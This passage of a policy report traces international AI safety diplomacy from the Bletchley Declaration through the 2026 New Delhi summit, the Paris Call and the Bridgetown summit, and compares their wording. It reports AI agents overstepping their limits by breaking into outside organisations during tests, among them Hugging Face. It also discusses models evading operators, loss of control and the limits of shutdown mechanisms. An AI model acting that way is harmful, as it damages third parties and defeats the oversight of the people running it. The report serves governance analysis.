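The other promise was to test models better in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. This is meant to make AI more reliable outside the English-speaking world, but it could also help prevent misuse. If a filter blocks a question about pathogens in English but misses it in Swahili, anyone with a translation program can get around the filter.

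Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise obliges a company to test for dangerous abilities or to hold back a model that has them. Stuart Russell told Nolan that "any commitments at all" were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

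### Safety in the working groups and side events

Brazil and Japan led the working group on safe and trusted AI. According to Transformer, the group planned before the summit to produce a Trusted AI Commons, with tools for evaluating models and reducing bias, and a "global governance framework for AI". IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, includes the commons but no global framework. The framework probably became the "Guidance Note on AI Governance", which is on the list along with a document on child safety.

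Shared tools would help a health ministry check a chatbot before hospitals use it, but the ministry would also need people who can run the tests and the legal power to reject the product. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* argues more generally that technical tools are necessary but that countries also need the institutions and laws to use them.

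The American delegation also brought some safety work. In the speech in which he attacked the focus on safety, Kratsios announced an initiative to develop "open, and secure" standards for AI agents. According to Brookings, the initiative is based at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute.

Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, but the summit's declaration does not mention it. An OECD panel discussed a new version of the Hiroshima process reporting system, through which AI developers disclose how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 agreed in 2023. AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and other groups held discussions on evaluation, where participants repeatedly raised the problem that new models quickly make tests outdated. Researchers from South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere had also planned to launch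 a Global South network on AI safety at the summit.

The Paris summit had similar side events. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), Alanoca and Okolo observe that such events have become the more formal home of the safety and ethics communities as the official summits narrow. Side events keep the research community together, but they cannot commit governments to anything.

### The case for a wider agenda

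Supporters of the new emphasis point out that only three African countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, while twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Most countries will never build a frontier model and are more worried that they won't be able to afford AI or that it won't work in their languages. Brookings cites India as a practical example because the country is using its existing digital public services to offer AI in 22 languages instead of trying to build every part of the technology itself.

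Access to computing is the hardest part. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. For a university in Nairobi, a cheap connection to a data centre may matter more than a common threshold for biological risk. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, thinks the world would benefit if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China, and credits India with rejecting that idea most confidently.

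There is also a safety argument for including the Global South, since countries that took no part in defining the risks have little reason to help enforce rules to address them. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of including these countries.

Some of the debate about "sovereignty", a popular word at the summit, was about systemic risk. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, argued that every hospital and government that relies on AI needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier might withdraw access. A bank supervisor would recognise this as a problem of substitutability. Mensch has a commercial interest in the argument because he sells an alternative to American models, but the dependence is still real. Kratsios used the word in nearly the opposite sense. For him, "real AI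 sovereignty" meant adopting the best available technology now, by which he meant American technology, while local companies developed their own.

### Too broad, or too commercial

Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried before the summit that seven themes would dilute the work begun at Bletchley. The declaration partly supports his concern. The number of themes explains why each got only a paragraph or two, but not why the paragraphs on security mention no specific danger. Nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so a sentence about AI and pathogens would not necessarily have been too divisive for a large meeting.

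Other critics think companies gained most. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. The two largest pledges Nolan reports were $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani Group. Spread evenly, these would provide a little over $50 billion in the first two years, so most of the investment Vaishnaw expected would have to come from elsewhere. The sums are still far more specific than anything in the declaration.

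Alanoca and Okolo report that civil-society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended, even though India, unlike previous hosts, had opened the summit to the public. They also note that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that a panel of women who criticised the industry's influence got the last slot on the last day, in a distant room. These details weaken the claim that the summit democratised the agenda, though they do not prove that companies wrote it.

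### Separate tracks for participation and safety

In a January 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin School, a group of researchers including Bengio proposed splitting the summit series into two tracks. The leading AI countries and companies would work on the safety and governance of advanced models in one, while a much larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest in the other. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), the group's update after New Delhi, repeats the proposal and also calls for a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings to complement the summits. At present each host sets its own priorities, so a subject can drop off the agenda when the summit moves to another country.

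Lucia Velasco, the lead author, explained the reasoning to Transformer by asking why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. A meeting of 90 delegations is a poor place to examine evidence that a developer's newest model has tried to evade its operators.

The difficulty is deciding which countries to admit to the smaller group. The leaders' session on testing at Bletchley left out China, and a safety track without China would miss one of the two countries that build most frontier models. If China were included, American officials might share very little. Countries outside the group would also bear the consequences of an engineered pathogen or a runaway agent with no say in how to prevent one, the same complaint that brought the summit to India. The proposal would be fairer if the smaller group had to report its findings to the larger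 one and answer its questions.

A secretariat and regular technical meetings avoid most of these problems. They would also have helped with the shared risk thresholds that ministers hoped for at Seoul, because someone would have been responsible for drafting them before the Paris summit.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that Geneva would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted rules. He urged smaller countries to organise so that a few powers do not control the governance of AI.

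By August the plan was more general. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, and promised that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda.

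The official priorities include the word "safe" again, but it describes the use of AI. Delegates at a summit on safe use could spend both days on chatbots in schools and hospitals without discussing what a frontier model might do before its release. The Swiss could still change course, as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the framework as open enough to take account of developments in a fast-moving field.

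## The return of frontier risk to diplomacy from mid-2026

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 did not contain the word "risk". On 9 November, six governments and ten AI companies signed a text in Paris that mentions cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. By then AI agents had broken into several outside organisations, and the heads of leading AI companies had briefed the UN Security Council. But the appeals and accords of that autumn are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed the two main international ones.

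### Evian and Geneva, before the incidents

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, held a meeting on AI at Evian in 2026, when France chaired the group. The signatories of the Paris text later listed the meeting, the companies' Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the summer's incidents. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the General Assembly created the Dialogue so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue had no mandate to write binding rules.

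The UN dialogue's main strength was its membership. According to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025), 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) says that 170 countries met in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). His figure is hard to reconcile with the 90 countries that had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, because the two numbers add up to more than the UN's 193 members.

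The Geneva agenda was closer to New Delhi's than to Bletchley's. Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons, people without access to AI, and protecting children. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, cited figures that 99% of deepfakes are sexual and 96% target women and girls, according to the United Nations in India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Guterres also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, as 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* reports.

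Frontier risk was also on the agenda. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first assessment. Guterres later summed up one of its findings as "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

Finlay wrote her article with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, with whom she had led the Dialogue's work on safe AI. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which ministers had also hoped for at Seoul. They complain that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work separately, and they want a formal link between the two groups before the next Dialogue in May 2027. The article dates from September, so the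 summer's events may have influenced its emphasis.

### The summer incidents and the September warnings

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency (2026) reported. Google has also reported hacking incidents, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Diplomats soon mentioned such incidents in their texts, but that alone does not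 prove that the incidents brought frontier risk back to diplomacy.

Financial regulators were among the first to raise the subject with governments. On 28 August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers. He called frontier AI one of the most pressing emerging risks, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. He was concerned about systemic risk in the financial sense, because many institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers.

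In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. A few days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Amodei also asked the US government to loosen competition law so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called this a red flag because a few Silicon Valley companies could write rules that keep competitors out. Cohere is one of those competitors, but his concern is reasonable because an agreement between companies to slow down is also an agreement to limit output, which competition law normally forbids. Governments can avoid much of this problem by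 setting the rules themselves.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to companies and governments on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The leaders who signed it make three requests:

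- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

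None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders neither created an agency nor specified any thresholds. The tests they call "mandatory" would be mandatory only if a law required them, and the signatories did not promise to pass such a law.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison works better for verification than for setting thresholds. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model could escape its operators' control. Large training runs would be easier to inspect.

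On 21 September the appeal had 22 signatories. They were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries represented. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The list had grown to 32 states and the Commission by 20 November, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report in Global Issues.

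Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a rights group in Berlin, thinks the initiative addresses the wrong problem. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that people are losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

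Spielkamp is right that enforcement would be quicker in the EU, where the Commission can already restrict a model's sale. Prison sentences are less plausible because hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if nobody had told the agents to attack. Enforcement by the EU and the US would do little for a country that has no one to investigate an incident.

### The Security Council on 23 September

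Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). By contrast, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during that week's debates, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. His figure covers every kind of concern about AI, so it doesn't show how many leaders were concerned about frontier risk.

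The next day the Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei (Associated Press, 2026) and from Bengio. Michael Kratsios, who had attacked "speculative risks" in New Delhi, represented the US and told the Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". This is a good argument for giving governments access to models before release so that they can understand them.

The Council can impose binding obligations on states, but this meeting was a briefing. The United States and China each have a veto, so any binding measure could pass only if neither voted against it.

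The former OECD official who criticised the briefing in IPS Journal for leaving out jobs, inequality and discrimination also objected to the choice of speakers. Apart from the representatives of member countries, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. There were no women, and nobody from civil society or the Global South. Ressa, the scientific panel's other co-chair, could have provided a different view.

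Many members warned that the Council should not choose subjects that intrude on the work of other UN agencies, which left jobs, inequality and rights to other meetings.

### A channel with China and an accord with companies

The United States made agreements on AI that month with China and with American companies, not through the UN. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (2026). Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In late November, Berliner Zeitung linked to a story that the two countries were setting up an AI hotline, which is probably the same as the incident channel.

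Such a channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese bank during a test. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might think it was deliberate. An early call could prevent retaliation, but only if the company already knew what its agents were doing. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to identify the agents as its own.

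The channel is also bilateral. If the agents broke into a bank in Nairobi, neither country would have to tell Kenya through it.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026) noted that it has no legal force, and Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes it as a voluntary code.

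No other government is a party to the accord. It is consistent with Trump's objection to international control in his UN speech a week earlier, because the companies made their promises to him. It also makes the later absence of Google and Meta from the Paris list harder to explain, since both had been willing to promise something about safety in Washington.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on frontier AI at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text remained open to new signatures afterward, so the number of signatories depends on the date.

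The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society groups also signed, including Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but did not include Sakana AI.

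| Date in November 2026 | States | Companies | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 10 | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | Government of the Netherlands |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | UN News, in Global Issues |
| 23 | 18 | 11 | Macron, quoted by allAfrica |

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. xAI is also missing from both published lists.

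Britain's signature is consistent with its earlier complaint that the 2025 Paris statement left out the harder questions of national security. Signing is a bigger change for France, which had hosted that summit and chosen its themes.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The introduction describes the aim as "safe adoption" of AI. The signatories want faster results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but unlike Amodei, they do not call for slower development. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. The difference matters little in practice because the word does not appear in any of the commitments that follow.

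The first commitment is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and the dangers of growing autonomy and misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), including loss of control. Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control are three of the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice. The signatories do not mention the fourth, harmful manipulation.

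They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could help small countries that cannot run their own tests. They want the international network of testing institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, to help make results comparable. Neither the framework nor the repository has a deadline.

The strongest sentence in the second commitment, on responsibility, promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The strength of this promise depends on the country. It would commit a company to following the AI Act in the EU, but would have no effect in a country without standards for frontier models.

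Governments also "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Weil suggested a treaty on liability judgments to address this problem. The signatories do not propose a treaty or any other solution.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but do not say to whom, how soon or in how much detail. Their promise on outside testing is even looser. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outsiders a week with a heavily filtered model could plausibly claim to have kept this promise.

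The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is more specific. It requires developers to be able to stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the July attack began, a test inside a company, but the promise has two gaps.

- It covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies that users have downloaded or that a model has made on someone else's servers.
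- A developer can use the mechanism only once it notices a problem. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, and according to Common Dreams nobody knew about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

The developers also do not specify when they would have to shut a model down. At Seoul, companies at least promised to set thresholds beyond which they would stop.

The other clauses for developers are mostly statements of principle. They "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, which alters an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but also favour keeping the benefits of open models. They recognise the importance of monitoring new abilities and of protecting researchers who report problems inside the company. The wording on a clear governance structure is "committed to working on", which promises only an effort.

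The third commitment is to share information and develop early warnings. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential "to prevent cascading systemic risks". They do not define the phrase, but "cascading" suggests they mean systemic risk in the financial sense. If a model finds a flaw in software that many banks use, an alert could give them time to fix it.

The clause on whistleblowers also uses the term "systemic risks" without defining it. Governments commit to offering secure channels for people who raise concerns about such risks. An engineer who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen has found a systemic risk in the EU sense, but her employer could use the financial sense to argue that the channel is not for her because the danger does not involve a cascade. Governments should define the term before anyone has to rely on it.

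The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and warning signs. They would also explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". This wording is weak, given that incident reporting was one of the three subjects on which they wanted immediate results, and especially given that the attack on Hugging Face had happened four months earlier.

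### The objection that the Paris Call lacks teeth

The French AI safety non-profit CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that the signatories have no common risk limits, so the hopes ministers expressed in Seoul remain unfulfilled two and a half years later. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China.

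The text supports this criticism, as it contains no penalties, deadlines or body to check whether signatories keep their promises. Macron later suggested one remedy, telling the Bridgetown summit that agreement to the principles should be a condition for market access. This would put pressure on Google and Meta, which sell in all of these countries. But a government would need a domestic law to exclude a company, and the principles would have to be precise enough for a court to tell whether the company had broken them.

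Much of the substance of the Paris Call is already enforceable for companies that sell in the EU. Seven of its ten original company signatories had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has stricter rules on testing and incident reporting. The Paris Call could add more in countries such as Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, if their governments build on it.

### Bridgetown and the inequality between countries

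The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Beforehand, Global Issues reported that about 150 participants were likely and Berliner Zeitung reported more than 250, both based on advance UN information. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers hoped Chinese experts would attend.

The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it and at the closing press conference, they asked for several things:

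- a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight;
- an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control;
- more investment in AI capacity in the Global South;
- shared regional pools of the chips that AI needs.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year. UN News reports that he asked them to "begin discussions", which is much less demanding. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, while allowing for different national systems. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes comparable assessments and common terms, so that one country could understand another's results.

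Bridgetown produced no binding obligations. Gill had said in advance that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and the organisers had planned no negotiated text. Berliner Zeitung called the result a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It was unclear which countries would formally join.

The summit responded to part of the criticism of the Security Council. It was co-hosted by a woman from the Global South, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley, and inequality between countries was one of its main subjects. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California could therefore do more damage in a country without such a team.

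Language is another source of unequal risk. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN scientific panel, said models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Models can also be less safe in these languages. The panel had just published a brief on why countries should test models in their own languages and held its second meeting alongside the summit, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports.

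Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts named no donors. If 100 countries shared that amount equally, each would get $30 million, which is about three times the yearly budget of the American testing center and would pay for a useful national team.

Mottley wants buyers to have more power as well. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Arthur Mensch had nearly the opposite worry in New Delhi, that a foreign supplier might switch off a model that a hospital needs. Mottley's switch would have the same effect on a hospital that had no substitute, and it would not stop an agent that attacks Barbados from servers abroad.

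Human rights and jobs received less attention. According to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, Mottley argued that AI should advance human rights and should not let a few companies profit from personal data. She also called for workforce training, which helps people use AI but does not provide for those who lose their jobs. None of the main requests dealt with job losses or algorithms that discriminate against applicants.

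The organisers excluded military AI, although Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to lead most of the year's work on the framework.

### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

In an interview with Bloomberg in the week of 14 September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after holding a meeting on AI safety with G20 ministers. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

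| | Financial Stability Board | Proposed Technology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The G20 founded it in 2009 | Canada had not confirmed its creation by 3 December 2026 |
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China | Undecided; Canada is talking to its allies |
| Main task | Monitor the financial system and recommend policies | Evaluate AI models before release |
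| Who acts on its findings | National authorities | Unspecified |

The Financial Stability Board shows that a body can be useful without a treaty or the power to punish anyone. It can also act quickly. In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, it was gathering information from members about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model (Claims Journal, 2026). A similar board for AI could circulate reports of incidents and near misses while governments argued about a treaty.

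But the Financial Stability Board relies on national supervisors to inspect banks. They can demand a bank's records and make it hold more capital. The same arrangement would be difficult for AI, according to the essay in IPS Journal. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members are officials with roughly the same powers. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

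Solomon's plan is therefore more ambitious than the body Canada modelled it on. To test a model before release, the board would need access that American developers now grant voluntarily to a few institutes. A more realistic plan would let those institutes run the tests and have the board compare the results and warn governments about incidents. This would still leave out any developer that refused to cooperate, unless its own government intervened.

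Canada has found some support in Europe. The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November about enforcing the AI Act also asked them to back the board. The EU is seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. European officials hope Trump will be easier to persuade now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen said working with Congress gave Europe a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.

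That hope may be too optimistic. Congress can pass AI laws, but the president conducts foreign policy and can veto bills. The United States also holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, which gives Trump considerable influence over both agendas.

The Canadian government's interest became more urgent at the end of November, when an apparent AI-enabled attack on its systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Solomon told a conference on 3 December the board had to be set up "very quickly". He replied "We're working with our allies" when reporters asked whether the board would definitely exist.

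## How far attention fell and recovered

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement of 2025, never in the New Delhi Declaration and 13 times in the Paris Call of November 2026. Relative to its length, the Paris Call uses the word almost as often as the Bletchley Declaration. Other measures give different results, and some of them capture interest in AI of every kind. The number of countries endorsing the texts has also changed considerably.

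### The declarations side by side

The counts use the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Élysée's copy of the AI Action Summit statement, an Indian embassy's copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026), and the Paris Call as the Government of the Netherlands published it. They follow these rules:

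- Only the body of a text counts, without its title, headings, footnotes or list of signatories.
- A hyphenated expression is one word. "Risk-based" counts as a use of "risk", but "fail-safe" and "safeguards" do not count as uses of "safe".
- A text mentions a danger even if the wording is general, as with Bletchley's "issues of control".
- A commitment is specific if an outsider could later check whether anyone had kept it.
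- The number of countries is the latest one reported, without organisations or companies.

The Bridgetown column is blank because press reports such as Xinhua's summarise the Call to Action without reproducing its text. A count based on a summary would reflect the journalist's word choice.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 | Bridgetown, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
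| Total words | 1,135 | 682 | 793 | 891 | 877 | |
| "Risk" per 1,000 words | 15.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 14.8 | |
| "Safe" or "safety" per 1,000 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 6.8 | |
| "Systemic" per 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | |
| "Frontier" per 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | |
| Biological misuse | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | |
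| Systemic risks in the report sense, out of six | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | |
| Specific commitments | Research network; another summit in 2024 | Another summit | Platform for public-interest AI; energy observatory; UN dialogue and scientific panel | None | Common evaluation framework; public repository; shutdown mechanisms; whistleblower channels | |
| Countries | 29 | 10 | 61 to 64 | 90 | 18 | |

A small error in the word totals would hardly change the rates. If the Bletchley text had 20 more words, its rate for "risk" would be 15.6 instead of 15.9. Single uses matter more because the texts are so short. One more "risk" in the Paris statement would double its rate to 2.5. But the gap between Bletchley and Paris is much too large to be an accident of drafting.

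As the row on commitments shows, the Paris Call has more specific promises than any of the earlier texts, but like them it has no deadlines. The only future dates in the five texts are meeting dates.

### Why "safety" is a poor guide

The Paris Call covers all three frontier dangers and the Paris statement of 2025 covers none, but the Call uses the words "safe" and "safety" at a lower rate. A count of those words alone would suggest that attention peaked at Seoul and had not recovered by November 2026.

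The Seoul Declaration uses the word "safety" twelve times. Four of these uses are in the titles of other documents and events, such as the AI Safety Summit. Five more are in the summit's formula of safety, innovation and inclusivity, which the leaders repeated with small variations in paragraphs 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. None of the remaining three refers to a particular danger.

"Risk" is a better word to count but has a similar weakness. Two of Seoul's four uses are in "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation, and the only use in the Paris statement refers to the integrity of information. "Frontier" is probably the best word to count because it is hard to use without referring to the most capable models. Its rate falls from 7.0 at Bletchley to zero at Paris and New Delhi, then rises to 6.8.

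The New Delhi text does not support the idea that governments simply replaced "safety" with "security", as Britain did when it renamed its institute. Outside its headings, the text contains "secure" or "security" three times, far too few to make up for the missing uses of "safety".

"Systemic" is the least useful word of all. It appears only twice, both times in the Paris Call.

### The opposite movement in slow social harms

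The row on systemic risks in the report's sense counts mentions of the six risks from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report: labour markets, the global divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. A text gets one point for each subject it mentions, even if it treats that subject as an opportunity.

By this measure, Paris in 2025 was the high point. Bletchley scores two, for the digital divide and privacy, and Seoul adds environmental sustainability. The Paris Call scores zero, or one if "cascading systemic risks" is read generously to include the failure of a widely used supplier. Its signatories did not mention jobs, energy or copyright.

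Frontier risk therefore came back without the wider agenda that had displaced it in Paris. This is partly because Emmanuel Macron had invited people to the meeting to discuss frontier AI. But it means the recovery in the first row of rates covers only one kind of systemic risk, and someone who cares mostly about employment would see a decline from 2025 onwards.

The scale is crude. A text that says AI may destroy millions of jobs scores the same as one that recommends training courses.

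### Other readings of the same texts

CEPA compared Bletchley with New Delhi soon after the 2026 summit and noticed the same contrast in the use of the words "risk" and "safety". It described the discussion as shifting gradually, from frontier laboratories to the use of AI across the economy at Seoul, and then to spending plans at Paris. The falling rates for "risk" and "frontier" fit this account well.

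CEPA went further and concluded that the world of Bletchley had "vanished". Nine months later, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which uses the word "risk" at nearly the same rate as the Bletchley Declaration. The Call came from a meeting outside the summit series CEPA was writing about, so it does not necessarily show that CEPA's conclusion was premature. The series has held no summit since New Delhi.

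Alanoca and Okolo also see New Delhi as continuing the move away from governance and safety that took place in Paris. They disagree that Paris was a high point for social concerns, because in their view sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central to any of the summits. Both accounts can be correct, since a host can put jobs and inequality in the final statement while giving the best places on the programme to investors and technology executives.

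### Two texts from one summit

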